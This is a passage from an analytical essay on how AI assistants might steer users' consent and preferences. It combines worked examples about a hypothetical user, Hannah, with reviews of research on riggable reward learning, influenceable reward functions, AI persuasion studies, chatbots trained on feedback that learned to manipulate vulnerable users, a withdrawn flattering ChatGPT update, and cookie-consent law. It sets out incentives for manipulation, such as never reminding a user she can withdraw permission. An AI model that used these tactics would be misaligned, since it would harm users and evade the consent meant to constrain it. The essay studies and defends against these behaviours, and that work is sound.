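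P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).

Here μ is a possible environment, such as one where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", and ξ is the agent's initial beliefs about which environment it is in. The rule η assigns reward functions based only on the environment. The agent's actions affect what it finds out about μ, but they can't change μ or η.

Unriggability is a weaker condition. The process is unriggable if the average of all the reward functions the agent might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, is the same for every policy (way of choosing actions). This must hold from every point in the history onward, not only at the start. Otherwise, the process is riggable.

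Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the child with two unpredictable parents shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, the result is certain to be banker, so η would have to assign banker to this pair of parents. If the child asks the father, η would have to assign doctor to the same pair, and no rule can do both.

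Armstrong and colleagues use a chess program to show how an unriggable process can still go wrong. A coin flip decides whether the program plays white or black, and it normally gets a point if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the goals so that it gets the point if the other side wins. The chance that it will need a white win is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the program does best by swapping the goals and then losing.

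### Two consent screens

Hannah's consent settings can go wrong in the same way. In the following illustration, the point values are invented and the refusal rates come from the French cookie-banner experiment. Suppose software chooses the screen that asks for permission to "encourage longer use". A user is worth 10 points to it if she grants the permission and 1 point if she refuses. If a share r of users refuse, the expected value of a user is

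V = 10(1 − r) + 1 · r = 10 − 9r.

With an even-handed screen, 17 percent refuse and V is 8.47. With a screen that hides the "no" button, 4 percent refuse and V is 9.64. Software that maximizes V will choose the screen that hides the button, even without a theory of why hiding the button reduces refusals. The process is riggable because the expected result depends on which screen the software shows.

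Suppose the hidden button annoys people enough to lower each user's value to the company by one point, whatever they answer. Users who agree are now worth 9 points instead of 10, and users who refuse are worth 0 instead of 1. The second screen is then worth 8.64, still more than 8.47. The software therefore chooses a screen that does worse with both groups, because it moves people from refusing to agreeing.

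Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy never does this under an unriggable process, and that every riggable process would lead to it under some relabeling of its reward functions. An auditor could look for the same pattern in a company's records. If a screen lowers satisfaction both among those who agree and among those who refuse, but stays in use after every test, the extra permissions are probably the reason.

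They also trained agents in a small simulated world. An agent could walk to a pile of money, worth 10 points to a banker, or to a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor. Each step subtracted 0.1 points. On the way, the agent could visit a parent to ask which career to follow. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Until it asked, its reward function gave the banker's reward half weight, so it took the money and earned 4.9 points. Under the doctor's reward function, which either parent would have given it, it would have scored −0.1.

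An assistant under the permission rule gains nothing by avoiding its first request, because the rule treats a missing answer as a refusal. But after Hannah has agreed, the assistant may gain by never asking whether she still agrees. If there is a 40 percent chance that she would withdraw her permission if reminded, a reminder lowers the assistant's expected score from 10 points to 6.4. An assistant that maximizes points would therefore never remind her, and this would not break the permission rule.

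Hannah's right to change her mind is part of the difficulty. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". To avoid this, people would have to settle a lot in advance, including exactly what counts as asking and what counts as an answer. The permission rule lets Hannah withdraw an authorization at any time, and giving that up to make the process mathematically tidy would be a serious loss. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to change.

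### The same consent rate from different people

A regulator might forbid any design that raises the overall consent rate. The chess example suggests how software could still gain under that rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the company's users are lonely and half are busy. A yes from a lonely user is worth 10 points, because she will talk for hours. A yes from a busy user is worth 2, and any refusal is worth 1. The software picks one of two wordings for all users before it has any information about them.

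| Wording | Busy users who agree | Lonely users who agree | All users who agree | Average value of a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Helps you get more done" | 70% | 30% | 50% | 2.7 |
| "Keeps you company" | 30% | 70% | 50% | 4.3 |

The chance that a user agrees is one half with either wording, so the process is unriggable, but it is influenceable because the wording changes who agrees. An auditor who compared only the overall consent rates would find no difference, even though the second wording moves the permissions to the people longer use is most likely to harm.

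Hannah's assistant has talked to her for a year, so it can tell whether she is lonely before it chooses the wording. If it shows "Keeps you company" to everyone, 50 percent of users still agree overall, but the process is now riggable. Once the assistant recognizes a lonely user, its choice of wording changes her chance of agreeing from 30 to 70 percent. The auditor would have to compare answers within every group that the software can recognize, preferably after assigning the wordings at random. This works for two large groups, but not if the software adapts its wording to each person.

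### The answer she would have given anyway

Armstrong and colleagues describe a counterfactual method for making any learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate it with a reward function in an envelope. If we tell an agent to maximize the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, it can't affect what the envelope contains. If we tell it to maximize whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own and put it in. The counterfactual method instead tells the agent to maximize the reward function the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put in its own message, but it learns nothing from that message about what would otherwise have been there.

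The designer picks a default policy and works out which reward function the agent would learn by following it in each possible environment. That reward function counts as correct whatever the agent actually does. In the simulated world, the default was to walk straight to the mother. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father, because he was closer, and expected 5.2 points. Judged by the mother's answer, it averaged 2.45. The counterfactual agent took the longer walk to the mother and averaged 5.0.

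The mother's answer was correct in this experiment only because the designers had made visiting her the default. If the father had been the default, the method would have protected his answer just as well. The method prevents the agent from changing the result, but it doesn't show that the result is right. For example, a settings page that recorded "on" whatever Hannah answered would also be uninfluenceable.

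Hannah has several possible baselines. One is the Hannah who never installed the assistant. She might never have tried running, so she might leave the exercise switch off. Another is the Hannah whose assistant answered her questions but never brought up its own settings. She might have tried running and liked it. Even an honest company would have to choose between these baselines, and its choice could determine whether the switch is on.

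Once the company has chosen a baseline, it has to estimate what Hannah would have answered under that baseline, which nobody can observe. As with the cookie banners, a randomized comparison could show how many permissions depended on the assistant's suggestions, but not whether Hannah's did. The company might predict her answer from her past conversations, but it would have to decide how confident to be in that prediction before overruling what she actually said.

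If the company turned on a switch because of a forecast that Hannah would have agreed, it would break the permission rule, which counts only explicit choices. It would be safer to use the forecast only as a veto, so that a switch is on only if Hannah has said yes and probably would have said yes without the assistant's influence. This would block some permissions that she has good reasons to give, because the forecast excludes anything useful she learned from the assistant along with any manipulation.

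### When the influence changes the judge

The counterfactual method relies on what Hannah would have wanted without the assistant. But if the assistant has changed what she wants, she may now reject that earlier judgment. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a model for such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

The Dynamic Reward Markov decision process extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In the standard model, the world is in some state s at each step, the agent takes an action a, the state changes, and a fixed reward function assigns a reward. The extended model adds the person's cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ. The transition probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)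 is the probability that action a leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′, so an action can change the reward function used to evaluate the next one.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it later stops, he goes back to his original state. The two versions of Bob give these scores for each step:

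| Who judges | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob wants the system never to show him such content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob always wants to see it. No policy is best for both, and we can't tell from the scores which Bob to believe.

Carroll and colleagues make this point with a second story that has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can urge her to exercise. Tired Diana dislikes being urged, but once she has exercised, she is energized and wants the trainer to keep urging her, even when she is tired. Many people who side with original Bob would side with energized Diana. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Hannah's page has a switch for each story, "challenge political views"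 and "encourage exercise", and the two switches might need different treatment for reasons not included in the model.

### Eight choices of judge

Which policy is best depends on whose reward function judges each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that make this choice differently. They test them on Bob and on other cases, including Derek, an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. The table shows the best policy under each objective when Bob starts in his original state and the system plans at least three steps ahead.

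| Objective | Who judges | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influence | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Encourage until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Natural shifts | The person as he would have developed without the system | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the system may not alter his development | Leave alone | Leave alone |
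| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged | A version that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Every version | All versions, each comparing the policy with inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Only the constrained objective and the every-version test leave both men alone without the designer having to pick the right version, but neither would get Diana off her couch. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight approaches either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

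### Judging by the present

Real-time reward sounds sensible because the person living through a moment seems the best judge of it. Carroll and colleagues consider it the closest match for recommender systems that learn to maximize clicks over time. If the system influences Bob at each of H steps, the total reward is −100 + 100(H − 1), because original Bob judges the first step and influenced Bob judges the rest. If it does nothing, the total is 10H. Influence earns 0 over two steps, compared with 20 for inaction. Over three steps it earns 100, compared with 30 for inaction, and the gap grows with each further step.

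The permission rule would delay this gain but not remove it. Suppose the system needs Bob's agreement first, and getting it takes five steps of permitted conversation that score zero. With the other scores unchanged, influence gives the higher total over H steps if −100 + 100(H − 6) is greater than 10H, which is true when H is at least 8. A system that talks to Bob every day would need to plan only about a week ahead.

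Shortening the planning horizon removes the incentive in Bob's case, but not in every case. A system is rewarded for clickbait immediately, because the reader clicks before finding out that the article is poor. A longer horizon helps there because it includes the reader's later loss of trust. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Carroll and colleagues show that a system can pick one video at a time, by its predicted effect on total viewing time, and still arrive through repeated retraining at the policy a long-term planner would choose. The same could happen with an assistant that picks each message by its predicted effect on how long Hannah keeps her subscription.

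Real-time reward can be defended on the grounds that influenced Bob really gains 100 at each step, so he is better off and original Bob was wrong to object, but only if the two versions' scores are on a common scale. If original Bob knew how the system adds up the points, he could block the influence by raising his objection from −100 to −10,000. Influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

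Another of their examples is harder to defend. The uninfluenced version of a person gives inaction 5 points and influence 0. The influenced version gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Both prefer inaction by 5 points, but the real-time objective still recommends influence at every step except the last, because the influenced version scores both options higher. If a year with the assistant made Hannah more generous with her ratings, a system that maximizes those ratings would gain from the change even if she never came to want its influence.

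### Judging by the past

A system that always uses the person's initial reward function gains nothing from changing opinions it will never consult. This solves the problem for Bob if he starts in his original state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, the best policy would be to draw him back in, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because the influenced Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

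Derek's case shows that an initial judgment can also favor changing the person. Because Derek initially gives a high score to being a poet, the system encourages him to become one and keeps him at it even after he comes to give each step −10. His new life changed what he wanted, although the system never tried to do so.

The date of the initial judgment matters as much for Hannah. If the company treats her January settings as final, it will respect a choice she made almost alone, but if it uses those from June, after the assistant has talked her into turning on all four switches, the same objective will preserve the settings the assistant persuaded her to choose.

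*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds that, in its model, stronger anchoring to users' historical preferences consistently makes the population worse off. Rapidly updating the AI's picture of what users value may offset some of this harm and partly prevent lock-in. But if the system can change those values itself, rapid updating brings back the problem with real-time reward, because the sooner the system adopts Hannah's new wishes, the sooner it benefits from having produced them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a similar process called "preference laundering", in which the system's own objectives become part of what the user wants over a long interaction.

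How fast the system should update therefore depends on why the person changed her answer. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines how people's moral judgments shift over time, makes this point about feedback for AI systems. A later answer may deserve more weight if she has thought the matter through, and less if the change is illegitimate. But a record of her answers doesn't show which kind of change it was.

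### Asking every version of the person

Carroll and colleagues also propose a test that avoids choosing one judge. A policy π passes if every version of the person that the system could bring about likes it at least as much as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ.

EU_θ(π) is the total reward that version θ expects from the policy, and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. The system picks a policy that passes and can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

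The test can permit influence. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and a system can encourage either career. The Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either one.

In Bob's case, only inaction passes the test. Over three steps, original Bob gives inaction 30 points. A single step of influence lowers his total to −80, so he blocks it. Influenced Bob gives inaction −300, but he can't block it because inaction is the test's baseline. So the test protects people from a harmful system but not from harm caused by inaction.

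The same thing happens in many other cases because each version of a person has a veto. Tired Diana blocks the trainer's reminders, even if energized Diana would be grateful for them. A more persuasive assistant makes the problem worse because it could produce more versions of Hannah, each with a veto over what it may do now. The test would be strictest for the most persuasive systems, which may be reasonable, but the test could also forbid them to do anything useful.

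"Doing nothing" is hard to define. A recommender system has to show something, so in their clickbait example Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Hannah's assistant likewise has to answer when she asks a question. Almost any answer could look like an improvement over silence, but far fewer policies would pass if inaction meant giving the answer of a careful and disinterested assistant.

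The model also cannot directly represent the wishes about influence that the permission rule records. Hannah may dislike a reminder when it arrives and still want the assistant to send it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions express such wishes only indirectly, and suggest that a richer model could let people evaluate the change from one reward function to another. An authorization does roughly this. But under the permission rule, the current version of Hannah always gives the authorization, and she may add or withdraw permissions as she likes. The rule resembles real-time reward in this respect, so a system that gains from permissions has a similar incentive to change the person who gives them.

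### Limiting how far a person may change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this model but reject the every-version test because following it would often mean doing nothing. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and try to limit it.

Their model separates the system's actions from the interaction structure, which covers how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. In Hannah's case, a reminder to go running is an action, while the layout of the consent screen is part of the interaction structure. In their model, designers and institutions control the structure, so an investigator can ask how much of a change in Hannah came from the learned policy and how much from the company's design. These two influences are harder to separate if the software also chooses the consent screen.

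Their limit on influence compares Hannah's preferences under the system's policy with her preferences under a baseline policy. The distance between the two may not exceed a fixed maximum at any step, and the sum of the distances over all steps must stay within a budget. The budget addresses gradual expansion, which a limit on single steps might miss. If the maximum is 3 and the budget is 20, a change of 2 units would stay under the maximum at every step, but if it lasted, it would use up the budget after ten steps.

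A drawback of this way of counting is that a lasting change uses more of the budget than a brief one, so a love of running that stays with Hannah for years would count as far more influence than an evening of political anger. The measure can also miss some influence because it compares average preferences. If the assistant were as likely to push Hannah to the left as to the right, the average might not move, even though she would end up with political views she would not have reached alone. As with the two wordings that had the same consent rate, an auditor would have to look beyond the average to find this influence.

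Kanwal and Tran add other constraints. One requires that the person, judging at the end, doesn't seriously regret how things went. By itself, this would have the same weakness as final reward, since Bob has no regrets after he is influenced. Another requires that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. This would count against the conspiracy theories whatever Bob thinks of them, and it might also explain why his case seems so different from Diana's.

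They leave the baseline open because the right comparison depends on the setting. For a teaching program it might be a human tutor, and elsewhere it might be as little intervention as possible. They also warn that a no-intervention baseline works badly if a person's current path involves serious harm, such as addiction. For "encourage longer use", a company could choose a baseline assistant that already tries to keep people talking. Its own assistant could then stay well within the budget while taking up all of Hannah's evenings.

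## Permission requests made by AI assistants

A system that gains from permissions has an incentive to steer them, but we can't infer from this how well a real assistant could do it. The cookie-banner experiments measured responses to fixed screens. Hannah's assistant can also tailor a request to her, repeat it, choose when to ask and draw on a year of trust, all of which should make her more likely to agree. Because each user gets a different request, an auditor can no longer inspect one design and know what everybody saw, though this variation doesn't by itself change anyone's answer.

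Many people were wrong about what closing a cookie banner did, and they had nobody to ask. Hannah can ask the assistant what a switch does before she changes it, though this could help her only if the answer is honest.

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to these guesses. They measured how much people told a chatbot about themselves, how close they felt to it, and how much it changed their opinions or donations. None measured whether an assistant can get users to give it more permission to influence them, so the studies are only indirect evidence about Hannah's switches.

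### A consent screen from an AI company

AI companies already ask for some permissions with ordinary pop-ups, and the banner results apply fairly directly to these. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, asked its users to let it train AI models on their conversations. Until then it had not trained on them unless users submitted feedback, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). The request was for data rather than for permission to influence anyone, but it involved the same design choices that the makers of Hannah's settings page would face.

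The Verge's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* describes Anthropic's pop-up, which had a large heading about updated terms and a big black "Accept" button. The request to use people's "chats and coding sessions" for training was in smaller print below, next to a switch that was already on. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* adds that the pop-up had a faint "Not now" button and that the request began with "You can help".

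Anyone who pressed "Accept" without changing the switch gave permission for training. Refusing took one more click, and "Not now" only postponed the question, because users eventually had to answer to keep using Claude. Early reports gave September 28 as the deadline, but Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) now gives October 8. It also says that users can change their choice at any time and are "always in control of this setting".

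The small print did name training as the use people were agreeing to. But Claude's users had to accept the new terms to keep using the product, and the button they pressed to accept also recorded a yes to training unless they had first noticed the switch and turned it off. Pre-ticked boxes had a huge effect in the German banner experiment for much the same reason, though Claude's users may have read more carefully than that site's visitors.

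Anthropic's help page *Is my data used for model training?* (March 2026) says the company uses chats for training if "you choose to allow us" to. A user who never saw the switch would count as having chosen to allow this, which would violate the permission rule.

Withdrawing permission doesn't undo its earlier effects. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning off the model improvement setting keeps new chats out of future training, but a user's earlier data stay in models that the company has already trained or begun to train. Similarly, if Hannah turns off "challenge political views", the assistant must stop arguing, but she keeps whatever opinions it has already given her.

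Anthropic was following a common practice. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports that six leading American developers train their models on users' conversations, and that some offer no way to opt out. A year later, James's (2026) guide to opting out, *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, still covered Claude.

### A form and a conversation

When a chatbot makes the request, people may not notice that they are making a decision. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) had 502 people each talk to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of instructions. The first set was ordinary, the second made the chatbot ask openly for personal details at every turn, and the third made it answer the user's question before asking. The fourth, which Zhan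 and colleagues call reciprocal, also made the chatbot sympathize, tell short stories about other people's experiences and promise confidentiality.

All three kinds of prying chatbot got more personal information than the ordinary one. The two blunter kinds got the most, but people found them intrusive and often gave false details. The reciprocal chatbot got less than the other two, but people trusted it about as much as the ordinary one, rarely reported lying to it, and didn't complain of discomfort.

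Zhan and colleagues also gave 50 other people a form offering a more personal chat in return for their details. The form's options were "Provide Data" and "Continue Without", and 12 people (24 percent) provided something. With the two most successful chatbots, 39 of 40 people and 40 of 43 people provided something.

This gap is much larger than the effect of hiding a "reject" button, but it probably overstates the power of conversation. Zhan and colleagues recruited the form group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, and they compared it with their two best chatbots. The form also made people decide whether to share data at all, while people with a chatbot were only answering questions, such as what they did for a living, and giving a single detail was enough to count as sharing data.

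That last difference may matter most for Hannah. Suppose she complains about her back, the assistant asks whether a little push would help on days like this, and she types "I guess so". If the software stores this as "encourage exercise: on", she has authorized a kind of influence without thinking of it as a setting. If the assistant had to send her to the settings page to turn it on herself, she would at least know she was deciding something.

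When the blunter chatbots pressed them, some of Zhan's participants also protected themselves by giving a made-up name or an approximate age. Hannah can't protect herself by giving a false permission, because the assistant would act on it as if it were real.

### Arguing for a switch

Once Hannah has turned on "suggest changes to these settings", the assistant may argue openly for the other switches. Current AI systems are very good at this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. The AI moved their ratings by about 14 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did. Elite debaters moved them by about 8 points more than the unrelated chat, although they had helped choose the issues and spent around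 eight paid hours preparing.

Most of the AI's advantage came from how much information it could deliver. It answered with 294 words on average in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. So an assistant limited to two sentences when it asks for a permission loses much of its advantage, but one that can discuss Hannah's training plan for 15 minutes keeps it. She might not notice if some of what it told her was wrong. In the experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no bearing on whether people felt that their partner had lied.

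Authorizing something is an act, though, and people can change their opinions without acting on them. Another of the experiments comes closer to measuring an act, although the stakes were small. Participants received a real £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm raised it by about 7 pence.

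In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on the people who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on whether people would give again.

This fading is reassuring about opinions but much less so about permissions. The charity kept the first donation after the argument's effect had faded, and a company likewise keeps an authorization. If a good argument in March persuades Hannah to turn on "encourage longer use", she may no longer find the argument convincing by December, but the setting will stay on until she thinks to turn it off.

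### Eight weeks of hidden influence

An assistant might instead shape Hannah's views for months before it asks for anything. The best test of this idea, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), found very little effect. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial assistant and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them ended the study with a single, openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

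On a yes-or-no version of the question, eight weeks of hidden argument moved support by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. A finer scale detected a small effect from the hidden argument, 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in its group never encountered the subject, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. How rarely the subject came up explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues estimate that the people whom the hidden argument reached shifted their views about a fifth as much as those in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments but were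 no more persuaded.

The result is strong evidence against the fear that an assistant could remake Hannah's politics by dropping hints, because Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm views and paid participants to keep chatting. They kept the instructions restrained and didn't train the model to persuade, so a determined company could go further, but it would also run a greater risk of being caught. Even with the restrained version, people rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it.

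An assistant can ask for permission without waiting for the subject to come up, and Hannah knows that it is asking, so the open conversation is the better comparison. With "challenge political views" off, the permission rule forbids the hidden method, which moved support by about 1 point. Awkwardly, with "suggest changes to these settings" on, the rule still allows the assistant to argue openly for its own permissions, and open argument moved support by 21 points. Hannah can change the subject, however, whereas the participants had agreed to have the conversation as part of a survey. Velez and colleagues give the same reason why laboratory studies exaggerate the danger.

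A smaller test in the same study may be the closest match to Hannah's situation. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed either to be balanced or to present social media more favorably. Participants knew the topic but not the slant. The slanted version moved their attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. If Hannah asked what "encourage longer use" would do for her, she would be in much the same position, because the assistant would choose what to emphasize about the topic she had raised.

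### Tailoring, trust and timing

Personal tailoring is one advantage an assistant has over a banner. It has attracted a lot of worry, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reviews two earlier results. In a 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and others found that tailoring arguments to a person added little compared with using a better model or a better strategy. But Matz and others found in 2024 that people judged ChatGPT's messages more persuasive when the messages fitted their personality.

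Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some got a chatbot with access to their earlier sessions, some got one with their answers to a long questionnaire, and the rest got one with no information about them. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on the repeated sessions than on the personal details it had. Those details did affect how people sought advice and shared information. If this holds over longer periods, Hannah's year of daily use may matter more than the file the assistant has on her, and a company that deleted the file would remove only some of the assistant's influence.

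It is less clear how far trust leads to agreement. In the study by Velez and colleagues, people who trusted the chatbot beforehand seemed to change their views more than people who didn't, but the difference could be due to chance.

Timing may matter. The hidden argument had about three times its average effect among people whose conversations had given an opening for it within a day of the final survey, and less than twice when Velez and colleagues widened the window to a week. Who fell into these groups depended on what people chose to talk about, so the comparison doesn't prove that recency caused the larger effect. But an assistant that chooses both when to argue and when to ask permission could argue shortly before it asks. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early analysis of why AI might persuade better than people, similarly points out that an AI never tires and can contact a user as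 often as works best. Its example is a program that encourages exercise.

A model can learn these methods in training without anyone designing them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and others trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate those users and behave normally with the rest, even when only 2 percent were vulnerable. Results from simulated users are weak evidence about real ones, but a milder problem soon appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

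It would not be hard to test permission steering directly on a platform like the one Velez and colleagues built. All participants would start with every permission switch off. A random half would have only the settings page, and the other half would also have an assistant that could suggest changes. The difference between the groups in the number of switches turned on after two months would measure the assistant's effect. The researchers could then turn every switch off and ask people to choose again without the assistant, to see which permissions they still wanted.

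### Showing people what the assistant is doing

If an assistant can steer Hannah's answer, warning her while it is happening might help. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested this with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money toward high-risk decisions. About half of the participants saw an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on small tags marked suspicious replies. Clicking on a reply highlighted the suspicious phrase, named the tactic and gave the aim it might serve.

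On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim without the warnings and 3.3 points with them. The warnings reduced the shift even though people challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 percent of their messages and went along with it without resistance in about 40 percent.

Because the control group got no warning, the experiment can't separate the effect of the detailed tags from that of the first notice. This matters in practice because a general notice is easy to provide. A line on Hannah's screen such as "the company may earn more if you turn this on" would always be true and wouldn't require any detection software.

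The detailed tags would be much harder to reproduce. Smith and colleagues took them from a plan in which the chatbot wrote down its tactic before each reply, and a company that wanted to steer its users' permissions would be unlikely to publish its assistant's plans. They had also tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but two of them agreed only moderately on the same 100 replies, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs.

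Velez and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor could repeatedly send a chatbot the same questions and look for answers that begin to lean one way, since hidden persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. This could catch an assistant that recommends "encourage longer use" to everyone. It would be less likely to catch one that recommends it only to people who have sounded lonely for a week, because a new test account has no such history.

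The auditor would need Hannah's conversations to check how the assistant asked for her permission. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026), the report of a meeting of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026, warns that the logs needed to hold AI systems that act on people's behalf to account can themselves become a form of surveillance. It proposes keeping layered records and disclosing only the parts a review needs. For Hannah's exercise switch, those parts would include what she wrote about her back. For "encourage longer use", they might include everything she told the assistant on the evenings when she had nobody else to talk to.

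## Rules on how permission may be asked for

A public rule about asking, such as "refusing must be as easy as agreeing", can stop the regress because neither Hannah nor the assistant has to authorize it. Lawmakers have written rules like this for requests to use people's data. Most don't cover influence, so they apply to Hannah's switches only by analogy, but some have been in force long enough to show how companies respond.

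### What counts as consent in European law

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) sets conditions on how a company gets consent as well as on the consent itself. The company must be able to show that the person consented. If it asks in a document that also covers other matters, the request must stand out and use plain language. People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. If these conditions applied to Hannah's switches, the company could not make a switch harder to turn off than on.

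The leading case on defaults concerns an online lottery that a German company, Planet49, ran in 2013. The entry page showed users two boxes. To take part, they had to tick the first, which allowed sponsors to contact them with offers. The second box was already ticked and allowed cookies that tracked their browsing for advertisers. A Frankfurt appeal court accepted the second box because users would realize that they could untick it.

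The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Planet49* (2019), holding that consent requires an action by the user and that leaving a pre-ticked box unchanged is not one. Pressing the button to enter the lottery didn't count either, because it showed only a wish to enter the lottery. The Court added that if a user leaves the box ticked, nobody can establish in practice whether she agreed, since she may not have read the text or even noticed the box.

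An auditor of Hannah's settings has the same difficulty. The Court resolved the uncertainty against the company, so none of the ticks count, including those of people who would gladly have ticked the box themselves. This is more reasonable as a legal rule than as a claim about whether those people really consented, because the company can ask again with an empty box.

The Court did not decide whether consent is freely given when entrants must agree to the sponsors' advertising to play, because the German court had not asked. The regulation requires judges to take "utmost account" of such conditions but doesn't forbid them outright.

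### Refusing as easily as accepting

In January 2022 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million over their cookie banners, as DW reported in *France fines Google, Facebook over cookies* (2022). Accepting all cookies took one click, but according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022), refusing them took five on Google's sites and three on Facebook's. The CNIL held that the extra steps discouraged people from refusing, so their consent was not free. The ruling in effect required the companies to make refusing as easy as accepting.

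An inspector who only counted clicks could miss the faults behind two fines that Google received in September 2025. The CNIL's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025) describes the fines, which totaled €325 million and were partly for advertisements that looked like emails in Gmail. They also concerned the process of creating a Google account, where refusing cookies for personalized advertising was harder than accepting them until October 2023. Google then added an equally easy button for refusing, but the CNIL still found the consent invalid because Google had not told people that they would get advertising cookies whether they chose personalized or generic advertisements.

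Hannah's company could do something similar with two identical buttons, one for "gentle" encouragement to stay longer and one for "active" encouragement. Both would take a single click, but neither would let users refuse encouragement.

The other fine, of €150 million, went to the clothing retailer Shein. The main banner on its website had buttons to accept or reject all cookies. But the CNIL's *Cookies placed without consent* (2025) reports that the site set advertising cookies before visitors had answered and kept setting new ones after they refused. Nobody could have discovered this from the banner alone. An auditor of the permission rule would likewise have to check what the assistant does after Hannah says no.

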